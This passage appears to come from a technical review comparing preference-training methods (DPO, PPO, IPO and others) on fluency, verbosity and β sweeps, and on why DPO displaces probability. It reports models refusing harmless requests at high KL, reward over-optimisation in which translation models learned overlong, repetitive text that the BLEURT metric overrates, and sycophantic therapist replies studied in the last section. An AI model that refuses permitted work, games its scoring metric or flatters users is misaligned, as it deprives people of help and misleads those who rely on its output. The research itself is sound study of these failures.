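The table in *Back to Basics* has no row for the model before preference training, so it can be used to compare DPO with PPO but not to show that DPO keeps a model fluent. Supervised training had already fitted Llama-7B to this kind of answer, so its perplexity on the test answers was probably lower than the 33.8 measured after DPO. DPO may therefore have made the model less fluent, though to a lesser degree than PPO did. *Back to Basics* concludes that RLOO and REINFORCE maintain fluency in comparison with the other methods, but without the missing row, readers can't tell whether these two methods also reduced it.

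Other studies include the starting model but test only PPO or only DPO. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports results for models of up to 500 million parameters before and after PPO, with perplexity again computed on reference text. PPO changed distinct-1 by no more than 0.04 in any of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) compares Mistral before and after DPO training on nursing notes. Perplexity started at about 15 and fell by more than 15%, while notes written by experts scored about 12. The study found no loss of fluency on this measure, though more formulaic text can also lower perplexity.

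### Whether PPO was a weak opponent

PPO did so badly on the HH dialogues that beating it was weak evidence of a good method. Vanilla policy gradient had a win rate 20 percentage points higher on the same data. It is essentially PPO without the limits on update size and with less reliance on the critic's predictions. Two experiments with a different base model, Pythia-6.9B, suggest that PPO's problem was worse in dialogue than in summarisation. PPO won 29.2% of comparisons on HH and DPO won 39.0%, but they were almost level on Reddit summaries, where PPO won 67.6% and DPO 66.6%.

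The judge's instructions may account for part of this. GPT-4 had to favour precise, concise summaries without irrelevant details, but for dialogue it had to pick the more helpful response, with no mention of length. An answer of 16.5 tokens is rarely long enough to be helpful. Length isn't the whole explanation, because RLOO's answers were much shorter than DPO's and won slightly more often.

PPO's result is not obviously due to too little tuning, since the researchers tried two learning rates for PPO and list no such search for DPO. PPO's nominal KL penalty was no stricter either. In theory, PPO, DPO and RLOO share the same optimum, but their answers averaged 16.5, 104.4 and 60.6 tokens respectively. Unless their effective rewards differed greatly, at least two of them must have finished far from the optimum.

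PPO can penalise a loss of fluency that DPO does not. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, in which the reference model never writes the third. PPO's KL penalty for writing that answer would be infinite. The DPO loss involves only the two answers in the preference pair. It approaches zero as the rejected answer's probability does, even if most of that probability moves to the third answer instead of the preferred one. If the third answer were gibberish, the model could lose its fluency while its DPO loss approached zero.

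PPO behaved better in *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a software library for this kind of training. Its developers trained Llama-2-7B with a low learning rate and several tricks to stabilise PPO. PPO's answers beat the supervised model's in 63.5% of comparisons, and DPO's did in 60.1%. Each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the difference is too small to rank the two methods. PPO's answers were also slightly longer than DPO's, so PPO doesn't always make a model terse.

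### Later comparisons

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), another early study, used HH data and got a different result from the film-review experiment. DPO had higher reward than both PPO and P3O, the paper's own method, but also higher KL. DPO won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O when the reward model judged and 45.4% when GPT-4 did. The paper suggests that the extra drift may have hurt the quality of DPO's text. That is plausible, but the four-point gap between the judges could have many causes other than fluency.

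DPO also produced long answers in later work. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), answers from the multilingual model Aya-23-8B averaged 138 tokens before preference training, 171 after RLOO and 234 after DPO. With training data in 23 languages, RLOO won 50.4% of direct comparisons, DPO won 41.3% and the rest were ties. With training data only in English, DPO did better on English prompts.

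Most other comparisons measure neither length nor fluency. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for instance, compares downstream performance across a wide variety of datasets. In *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization* (2024), Liu, Agarwal and May trained Llama-2-7B to rewrite English essays in the style of writers with a different native language. On a combined score for style and preserved meaning, the supervised model got 0.659, PPO 0.665 and DPO 0.767. DPO also preserved meaning slightly better than PPO, but the main results don't include a fluency score. In preliminary experiments, rewarding style alone sometimes produced models that wrote nothing or almost nothing, so Liu and colleagues added a penalty for changing the text's length.

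Studies that rate fluency directly usually omit either PPO or DPO. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three native speakers rated 200 suggested edits on a five-point scale. Average fluency was 3.48 for an earlier PPO system, 4.38 for a LLaMA model without the paper's training and 4.46 for the same model after GRPO. The comparison has no DPO model, and the PPO system is a separate baseline, so its low score may not be due to the algorithm.

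*AuthorMix* (2026) compares DPO and GRPO versions of Liu and colleagues' system but does not include a PPO version. It uses an automatic classifier of grammatical acceptability, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with human fluency ratings across 250 texts. Such a classifier could help compare PPO with DPO on many outputs, with human ratings as a check.

The closest recent comparison is by Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained Llama-7B on a mixture of general instructions and safety examples. For PPO, they set β to 0.4 to keep KL below 6 nats, because the model refused far more harmless requests above that level. For DPO, they set β to 0.1. A much larger Llama model compared the answers with reference answers on several criteria.

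| Model | As concise as the reference or more so, familiar prompts | Same, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 61.2% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 62.1% | 56.1% |
| DPO | 43.1% | 25.6% |

These figures are for temperature 1. DPO made the model much wordier, while PPO left it about as concise as before or more so. The judge agreed with human annotators on conciseness only 63% of the time, but the gap between the methods is large. Janiak and colleagues note that an earlier PPO model, trained on the instruction data without the safety examples, strongly tended to give long answers, so the training data can matter as much as the algorithm.

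The judge also rated "linguistic correctness", a measure close to fluency that covered spelling, punctuation, syntax and style. The paper doesn't report PPO's score on it. For a second model, Qwen2, it reports only how much the score changed between familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and only for methods other than PPO. The change was less than 0.05 for both the supervised model and the DPO model. DPO therefore didn't make linguistic correctness noticeably more sensitive to unfamiliar prompts, but it could still have lowered the score on both kinds. Published fluency ratings of PPO and DPO models trained on the same data seem to be very rare, if they exist at all.

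## DPO at different values of β in summarisation and translation

Both *Back to Basics* and the study by Janiak and colleagues used DPO only at β = 0.1, so neither shows how much DPO's wordiness depended on β. Other researchers have trained the same model with DPO many times, changing only β. Most measured general quality, but one translation experiment measured properties of the text that reveal a breakdown.

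### Three losses

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs, trying seven values of β with each of three losses: DPO, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration).

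All three losses depend on how far training has widened the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, compared with the reference model:

Δ = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The loss for one pair is then

- DPO: −log σ(βΔ)
- IPO: (βΔ − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − βΔ)

| βΔ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
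| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. SLiC's loss falls to zero at a gap of 1/β and stays there. IPO's loss is lowest at that same gap, which is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 20 nats at β = 0.05, and rises beyond it.

### The rise and fall of the win rate

GPT-4 Turbo compared 256 summaries from each model with human-written ones. For all three losses, the win rate first rose as KL from the reference model grew, then fell. Runs with a low β did best after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse while KL kept rising. With 128 pairs per batch, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150, so these models peaked soon after warm-up ended. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints per epoch, so the position of the peak is approximate.

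The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same β. Its win rate was lower and began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO tended to keep KL lower than DPO did at the same β, which fits the shape of its loss.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reward-model RLHF also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate but don't favour this formula.

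Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking the two answers in a pair was strongly related to the win rate, so these statistics would not have warned of the decline. They also plotted the win rate against the fall in the preferred answers' probability and found the same hump. Some fall in that probability went along with better summaries, and a larger fall with worse ones. A smaller set of runs, with Gemma 2 2B on the HH dialogues, showed similar over-optimisation for DPO and SLiC.

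These win rates don't show that fluency followed the same curve. They also depend on the sampling temperature, and the models wrote these summaries at temperature 1. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on the same Reddit data at β = 0.1 and found almost no benefit at that temperature. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 23.4% of the time, against 22.3% for the supervised model. At temperature 0, the figures were 50.4% and 36.7%.

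Chen and colleagues also ran their own sweep at temperature 0. The judge was PairRM, a small reward model whose win rates were close to GPT-4's. They removed the pairs whose two summaries seemed closest in quality.

| β | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 59.0% |
| 0.3 | 10.0 | 63.7% |
| 0.1 | 26.8 | 62.5% |
| 0.07 | 57.1 | 71.5% |
| 0.05 | 60.3 | 70.3% |
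| 0.025 | 97.0 | 67.9% |

The win rate peaks at β = 0.07, but with 256 summaries each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop from 71.5% to 67.9% could easily be chance. The decline after the peak is much clearer at temperature 1.

### Translations three times too long

The same paper's translation experiments show much more obvious damage. Chen and colleagues started from BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, and had it generate 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence in an older test set. They scored the translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, and paired the best with the worst. This produced about 16,000 preference pairs, and a smaller French dataset produced about 800.

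After DPO, the researchers evaluated the translations with four measures:

- BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how many of the translation's runs of one to four words also occur in a human translation. A run earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the human version, so repeating it lowers the score.
- The length ratio is the length of the output divided by the length of the human translation.
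- BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings by comparing an output with a human translation.
- COMET is a similar network that also reads the original sentence.

| Model | KL (nats) | BLEU | Length ratio | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, before DPO | 0 | 17.6 | not given | 77.9 | 61.6 |
| Chinese, β = 0.1 | 174.1 | 7.2 | 3.01 | 70.2 | 67.7 |
| Chinese, β = 0.2 | 68.1 | 20.8 | 1.10 | 80.8 | 66.2 |
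| Chinese, β = 0.5 | 51.0 | 21.2 | 1.11 | 80.8 | 66.5 |
| Chinese, β = 1.2 | 32.0 | 22.4 | 1.09 | 81.3 | 67.1 |
| French, β = 0.1 | 53.6 | 25.8 | 1.40 | 82.3 | 74.7 |
| French, β = 0.3 | 30.8 | 23.7 | 1.60 | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| French, β = 0.5 | 16.7 | 36.8 | 1.00 | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| French, β = 1.2 | 11.8 | 38.8 | 0.98 | 86.5 | 76.5 |

For Chinese, the results barely change between β = 1.2 and β = 0.2, then collapse at 0.1. Chen and colleagues describe the failed models' output as long, repetitive translations that BLEURT doesn't penalise. The worst Chinese model has the highest BLEURT score. The training pairs had also been chosen using BLEURT, so the model had learned to produce text that BLEURT overrates, much as GPT-2 did with its sentiment classifier in 2019. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit during training, but here the model still picked up the errors of the metric used to label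 its data.

The extra length is enough to explain the fall in BLEU. If the model at β = 0.1 had written everything that the model at β = 0.2 wrote, then added text that matched nothing in the human translation, its BLEU would have been about 20.8 × 1.10/3.01 = 7.6, close to the actual 7.2. The output may therefore have contained a reasonable translation followed by a lot of surplus text.

An average length ratio doesn't show how many translations went wrong. Every output might have been three times too long, or a tenth of them might have been twenty times too long while the rest were normal. The second case would suggest a model that usually writes well but sometimes fails to stop. The researchers used beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step. This may also have contributed to the excess length, because searching for high-probability text can itself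 lead to loops.

As β fell from 0.2 to 0.1, KL rose by a factor of 2.6 and the length ratio by a factor of 2.7. KL adds up over tokens, so the longer text could account for the whole increase, with no more drift per token. This comparison is rough because the researchers estimated KL from random samples but measured length on beam-search output. Chen and colleagues suggest using a large KL as a warning sign of this failure, which may work partly because KL increases with output length.

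The French results show that the KL value at which translations degrade varies between models. The French model's translations were already 60% too long at 31 nats, while the Chinese model's were close to normal length at 68. The French runs used far fewer training pairs. They also skipped further supervised training beforehand, because the researchers had found that it made the model repeat itself. If the French sentences were shorter, 31 nats would also mean more drift per token.

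### Why β had to be higher for translation

A β of 0.1 ruined the Chinese translations but was a cautious setting for the Reddit summaries. The way researchers obtained the preferences may explain some of this difference. If γ is the true probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l, the ideal DPO policy satisfies

π\*(y_w|x)/π\*(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) · (γ/(1 − γ))^(1/β)

Suppose three in four judges prefer the first of two answers, so γ = 0.75. At β = 1, the ideal policy triples the odds of the first answer relative to the second. At β = 0.2 it multiplies them by 243, and at β = 0.1 by 59,049.

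People often disagree about Reddit summaries, which keeps γ away from 1. In the translation data, a program picked the best and worst of 32 translations by BLEURT score. It would always pick the same ones, so γ was effectively 1, which makes the factor infinite at every β. The length and speed of training then limit drift, and a low β allows the gap to grow much wider before the updates fade.

The formula also suggests adding near-ties, pairs of almost equally good answers, to the training data as a remedy. When two answers are equally good, γ is 0.5 and the factor is 1 at any β, so the ideal policy keeps the reference model's odds for that pair. Chen and colleagues added an equal number of near-ties to the translation data, pairing the two different translations of each sentence whose BLEURT scores were closest. At β = 0.1 on Chinese, KL fell from 174 to 51, the length ratio fell from 3.01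 to 1.16, and BLEU recovered from 7.2 to 20.3. On French, the length ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.00. The near-ties lowered quality slightly, since the best BLEURT score on Chinese was 66.6 with them and 67.1 without them (leaving out the model that wrote overlong text).

To avoid this cost, the researchers changed the loss so that it gave ties a probability of their own. They tried two established models of paired comparisons, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson. On Chinese, both methods matched DPO's best translation scores at lower KL. On French, some of the runs went wrong in ways that a higher β should have prevented:

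| French model | β | KL (nats) | Length ratio | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.3 | 19.9 | 1.07 | 35.4 |
| Davidson | 0.5 | 51.9 | 4.35 | 8.4 |
| Davidson | 0.7 | 12.8 | 1.06 | 36.6 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.3 | 15.5 | 1.10 | 36.1 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.8 | 10.9 | 1.28 | 29.9 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.2 | 11.8 | 1.57 | 24.4 |

The Davidson model's failure at β = 0.5, between two good results, may be an accident of one training run, since every run used the same random seed. The Rao–Kupper trend is harder to dismiss because the length ratio never falls as β rises through seven settings from 0.3 to 1.2. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger regularisation resolves the problem holds for ordinary DPO in their tables, but not for the Rao–Kupper model's French translations, which were almost as overlong at the highest β (KL of only 12 nats) as at β = 0.1 (length ratio of 1.60, KL of 47 nats).

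### When verbosity is a loss of fluency

A translation has to convey fixed content, so one that is three times too long must contain repetition or invented material. Summaries have some freedom in what they include, and chat answers have a great deal, so a longer chat answer may just explain more.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured this growth in length by training Pythia-2.8B on the HH dialogues and the Reddit summaries at β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. DPO's answers averaged about twice the length of those in the training data, and a lower β made them longer. The data alone explain little of this growth, since preferred answers were only 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and 8% longer in the summaries (37.9 against 35.2).

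On the dialogues at β = 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the supervised model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate was already at its highest by then, while length and KL kept increasing over the rest of the two epochs. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour long ones, so the early gain in win rate may partly reflect length.

Park and colleagues traced the growth to the way DPO generalises. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset. On answers the trained model wrote, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. A check on held-out pairs would therefore have missed the bias.

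This verbosity counts as lost fluency if an answer keeps rephrasing what it has already covered, or if the model can't bring it to an end. Five new, relevant sentences are still fluent, even if the reader wanted one. Measuring the share of answers that reach the token limit, and the amount of repetition within stretches of equal length, would help separate these cases. The study reports average lengths and win rates, so it establishes only verbosity. The DPO answer about stretching in *Back to Basics* uses "minor" six times, which suggests that some of the extra length is repetition.

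To control length, Park and colleagues subtracted α points of reward per token from the RLHF objective and derived the DPO loss again. The new loss is

−log σ(βΔ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. On the dialogues they tried an α of 0.01. At the start of training, when Δ = 0, every pair in ordinary DPO has a weight of 0.5. With the penalty, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer has a weight of σ(−0.5) = 0.38, and one whose preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.62. The model thus learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

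With this penalty, models trained at a low β wrote answers about as short as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. They had also drifted further from the reference model than the β = 0.5 runs. A model can therefore move far from the reference model without writing longer answers, and KL and length were only weakly correlated in these experiments.

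Controlling length didn't prevent over-optimisation, however. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same penalty to the Reddit summaries, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, so DPO must have been exploiting something besides length. They suspected that the penalty might even make the decline worse.

### Writing quality in a 2025 model

A more recent experiment used ratings that come closer to fluency. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from overusing stock phrases. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, for example, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human writing. Wherever the model began such a phrase, they recorded the first token as rejected and a plausible alternative as preferred. They then trained Gemma on these single-token pairs with DPO at β = 0.1 until it ranked 85% of them correctly.

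DPO removed 80% to 82% of the unwanted phrases, but writing quality fell by 6 to 15 points out of 100, as scored by GPT-5 using a rubric for formatting, coherence, repetition and overall quality. Banning the phrases' tokens outright damaged quality even more. Paech and colleagues report severe repetition, spelling and grammar errors, and incoherence, but they don't separate DPO's effects from those of the ban. DPO's scores fell especially sharply in stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition can build up more.

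They also varied β from 0.01 to 1.0. Quality fell by less than 1% at β = 1.0 and by much more at the lower values. They regard β as a coarse tool, because a high value impairs learning and a low one lets the model's token scores move too far from the reference model's.

Their own method, FTPO, lets the scores of the preferred and rejected tokens move fairly freely, and adds a squared penalty on any change to the score of every other token in the vocabulary. It removed 83% to 92% of the phrases while keeping quality within 1% of the original model's, so training on these preferences didn't have to damage the writing. The explicit penalty on the rest of the vocabulary probably made the difference, together with a rule that stops training on a pair once the preferred token is far enough ahead. Training a model to avoid words it tends to produce is an unusual use of DPO, and ordinary preference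 data may do less damage.

### Low values that did no harm

In the nursing-note study, a low β made almost no difference to perplexity. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* reports perplexities of 14.2, 14.0 and 14.1 at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, all better than before DPO. But the paper's main finding is that perplexity fell by more than 15%, from about 15, at β = 0.1. That is hard to reconcile with the 14.1 reported for the same β, so the tiny differences between the three values mean little.

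The data may have made fluency easier to preserve. The preferred notes were GPT texts that experts had checked, while many of the rejected ones were original notes full of informal abbreviations, so learning to favour the preferred notes meant learning to write standard prose. The learning rate was also very low, at 5 × 10⁻⁷, and training lasted one epoch.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, offers another reason why a very low β can look harmless: the model may hardly train at all. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the gap Δ is

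−β · σ(−βΔ)

At the start of training this is −β/2, so dividing β by ten also divides the first gradient by ten. Lowering β therefore both loosens the constraint and slows learning.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. KL reached 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002. KL fell again at lower values of β, and at the lowest value the model stayed close to the reference model.

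A simple calculation reproduces this shape. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of the derivative falls below some threshold τ. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the gap gives

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the derivative starts below the threshold, so the model never changes. The gap is widest at β ≈ 4.6τ and narrows above that. Kruzhilov's data suggest that τ is about 0.0006, in which case the model would not change for β below 0.0012 and the gap would be widest near β = 0.003.

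The summarisation and translation experiments used RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size. This rescaling hides most of this effect until β is very small, which is probably why a lower β generally produced more drift in those experiments. Two papers with the same low β can therefore have very different results if their optimisers or learning rates differ.

DPO runs with nearly the same training loss can differ widely in KL and benchmark scores. Kruzhilov compared two runs on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their losses were nearly identical because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. But their KL differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by about 14 points. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed in KL by a factor of about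 10. The proposed fix is to divide the loss by β, which makes the losses comparable without changing the optimum. Kruzhilov measured benchmark scores and likelihoods but not fluency, so it isn't known whether the runs with the highest KL also produced less fluent text.

Another recent sweep, *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), may include a collapse. It trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at many values of β. At β = 0.002, one evaluation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave a score of zero. The paper calls this score degenerate and treats it as missing data when comparing GSM8K with its other tests. Garbled answers or a fault in the scoring could have produced the zero. *The Viscosity of Logic* used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times that of the nursing-note study, although it trained only small added matrices and not the whole model.

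### Adjusting β during training

Since the best β depends on the data and the optimiser, several researchers have tried to adjust the constraint automatically. β-DPO, from 2024, sets β for each batch and raises it when the gaps between preferred and rejected answers are large. TR-DPO, from the same year, keeps β fixed but regularly updates the reference model with the model in training. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced ε-DPO, which chooses a β for each pair:

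1. The program estimates how strongly the model would favour the preferred answer if β were slightly lower or slightly higher. It does this by moving the model's token scores a little away from the reference model's, or a little towards them.
2. If a lower β would separate the two answers better and a higher one would separate them worse, the program uses β/(1 + ε) for that pair.
3. If the opposite holds, it uses β/(1 − ε). Otherwise it leaves β alone.
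4. The average of these values becomes the starting β for the next batch.

With ε = 0.01, for instance, a β of 0.1 would become 0.099 or 0.101. These small changes accumulate over training. The method needs no extra passes through either model, because DPO already computes both sets of scores.

The researchers tested ε-DPO on Llama 3 8B with AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark gives a plain win rate and one that corrects for the length of the answers. (The figures for β-DPO and TR-DPO come from those methods' own papers.)

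| Method | Win rate, corrected for length | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| TR-DPO, gradual updates | 43.5% | 46.8% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% |

TR-DPO has the highest uncorrected win rate but loses 3.3 points after the length correction, so some of its success probably comes from longer answers. ε-DPO's win rate rises slightly after the correction. In a second experiment, on the HH dialogues with β between 0.01 and 0.5, TR-DPO drifted further from the reference model than DPO or ε-DPO and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL. Lee and colleagues report no perplexity, repetition or fluency ratings, so the gains concern general quality.

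β-DPO and ε-DPO also make opposite choices about which pairs should have a higher β. β-DPO raises it for pairs with a large gap, in order to keep the model from moving too far on examples that it already ranks confidently. ε-DPO tends to raise it for pairs that the model finds confusing. Since a higher β also enlarges the gradient, Lee and colleagues interpret this as a stronger training signal on the difficult pairs.

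## Why DPO can produce repetition and text that does not stop

For a given β, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes much less likely.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −20 nats and the rejected answer −22. After training, the model gives them −30 and −42. The log-ratios are then −10 and −20, so the gap Δ is 10 nats. The loss has dropped from log 2 ≈ 0.69 to −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31, but the preferred answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than before training. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had stayed at −20 and the rejected one had fallen to −32.

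Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the probability of the preferred answers. The two answers started with only about 2.3 billionths of the total probability between them, so no reader would notice if all of it went to other texts. The harm comes from side effects, because the model uses the same weights for every text it writes and training can't change the probability of one answer alone. A fall of 10 nats spread evenly over 40 tokens makes each token about 22% less likely, and the same tokens may lose probability in similar sentences too.

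The probability of preferred responses can keep falling throughout training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on Reddit summaries for four epochs at β = 0.01. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. The figure was only 35.57% for a much smaller Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, so DPO doesn't always produce such a steady decline.

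### Probability on answers outside the data

Rafailov and colleagues use a case with three possible answers to show how little the loss constrains the model. The data contain two contradictory votes, one for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model does too. The policy can therefore minimise the loss by splitting its probability evenly between A and B, or by putting nearly all of it on C, which nobody has rated, and splitting the rest evenly.

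The contradiction's only role here is to give the loss a minimum at a finite gap. With a single vote for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and A and B can still both lose probability, because subtracting the same number from both log-ratios doesn't change the gap. Real data leave the model's probabilities far less constrained, since a dataset of 100,000 pairs fixes at most 100,000 differences among a vastly larger number of possible texts.

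This freedom can affect training even when the data contain no contradiction. Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem in which a small recurrent network makes a series of three-way choices. They trained the network on one preferred path, then applied DPO to a single pair of paths. Both paths in the pair lost probability, while some paths absent from the data gained a substantial share. The same happened with IPO and SLiC.

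Pipano and colleagues take the argument further. The original derivation of DPO starts from an objective with a KL penalty that covers every possible answer. They prove that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Write t for an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, r for its reward, and r′ for the highest reward among answers outside the dataset. If no answer in the data has a reward above r′, the best policy for this second objective gives each of them

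t = exp((r − r′)/β − 1)

Since r is at most r′, t is at most 1/e ≈ 0.37, so every answer in the data loses at least 63% of its probability. The rest of the probability goes to the outside answers with the highest reward. The condition is easy to meet, because the dataset usually holds only two answers to a prompt and some other answer is probably at least as good. But no one has compared those outside answers, so an estimate of their reward may be badly wrong.

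The result describes ideal solutions, but a real run starts at the reference model and stops before reaching one. The result shows that all the probability can move to texts outside the training data, but we need to look at the training steps to see which texts gain it.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace where probability goes when training makes a rejected token less likely. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose one training step of size η lowers the log-probability of a rejected token that has probability p. The step reduces that token's score by η(1 − p) and raises every other token's score by η times that other token's probability. The score of the most likely other token therefore rises most.

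An invented example with four tokens and a large step (η = 2) shows the consequences:

| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75.2% | 28.9% |
| B | 30% | 20.6% | 58.5% |
| C | 9% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| D | 1% | 0.05% | 1.1% |

D had a probability of only 1%, but the step against it raised A by 15 percentage points and lowered both B and C. C's probability more than halved, even though C was not the rejected token and might begin a good answer. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and one other token is already much more likely than the rest. A step against A, the most likely token, raises all the others instead.

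DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. At the first token where the two answers differ, the upward and downward pushes act on the same set of probabilities, and their side effects on the other tokens cancel. After that token the two answers have different contexts, so the side effects no longer cancel and squeezing can occur.

To look for the effect in real models, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from the HH dialogues or UltraFeedback, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers, rephrasings of both and other texts, and almost all of them fell. They also took the model's most probable token at every position in each preferred answer and added up the log-probabilities of those tokens. Over eight epochs this total rose from −113 to −63 nats. In an answer of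 100 tokens, that would mean the most probable token's typical probability rose from 32% to 53%.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening explains repeated phrases, because a model that puts more probability on its most likely tokens falls into loops more easily. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't count repetitions. The model also predicted each token from the preceding text of the dataset's answer, so it couldn't enter a loop of its own. They trained for eight epochs, which is much longer than a typical DPO run. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that process images and text, and links it to rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely.

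Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, give a related explanation based on the derivatives of the loss. The derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as large as the derivative with respect to the preferred answer's probability. This ratio would be e¹², or about 163,000, at the end of the example that opened this section. They conclude that DPO increasingly just suppresses rejected answers and loses its ability to steer the preferred ones.

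That factor exaggerates the imbalance. Training adjusts token scores, which relate more directly to log-probabilities, and the loss's derivatives with respect to the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. A smaller imbalance remains for individual tokens. An update moves the score of a token with probability p by η(1 − p), so raising a token at 90% moves its score by 0.1η, while lowering a token at 1% moves its score by 0.99η.

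Yan and colleagues also trained a toy model with ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred answers gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. This drop was mild when the model initially gave fairly high probability to both the preferred and the rejected answers. The model saw the same few examples for hundreds of epochs, and Yan and colleagues note that the toy model amplifies effects that are weaker in real models.

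In this toy model the probability spread to unseen answers, which could produce irrelevant or incoherent text. Ren and Sutherland instead found that it concentrated on the outputs that were already most likely, which would encourage stock phrases and loops.

The last column of the four-token table also suggests a way to use DPO against repetition. If the rejected answers are loops that the model itself tends to write, each step lowers the probability of a likely token and raises the probabilities of the alternatives. Paech and colleagues likewise always rejected a token that the model had just chosen, and DPO removed most of the stock phrases in their experiment.

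### Loops in therapy dialogues

The squeezing effect concerns which words a model favours, but a model also has to produce a special end-of-text token to stop. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured what DPO does to that token, using Chinese-language models that play a therapist talking to an autistic child. When the child says something false or changes the subject, the therapist should correct the error or return to the question. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it went along with the child instead.

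Each training pair contained a suitable reply and a sycophantic one. GPT-4.1 had written one of the two by minimally editing the other. After supervised training on therapy dialogues, the researchers ran DPO on 912 of these pairs for three epochs at β = 0.08. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 182 new dialogues in which the child made an error or evaded a question.

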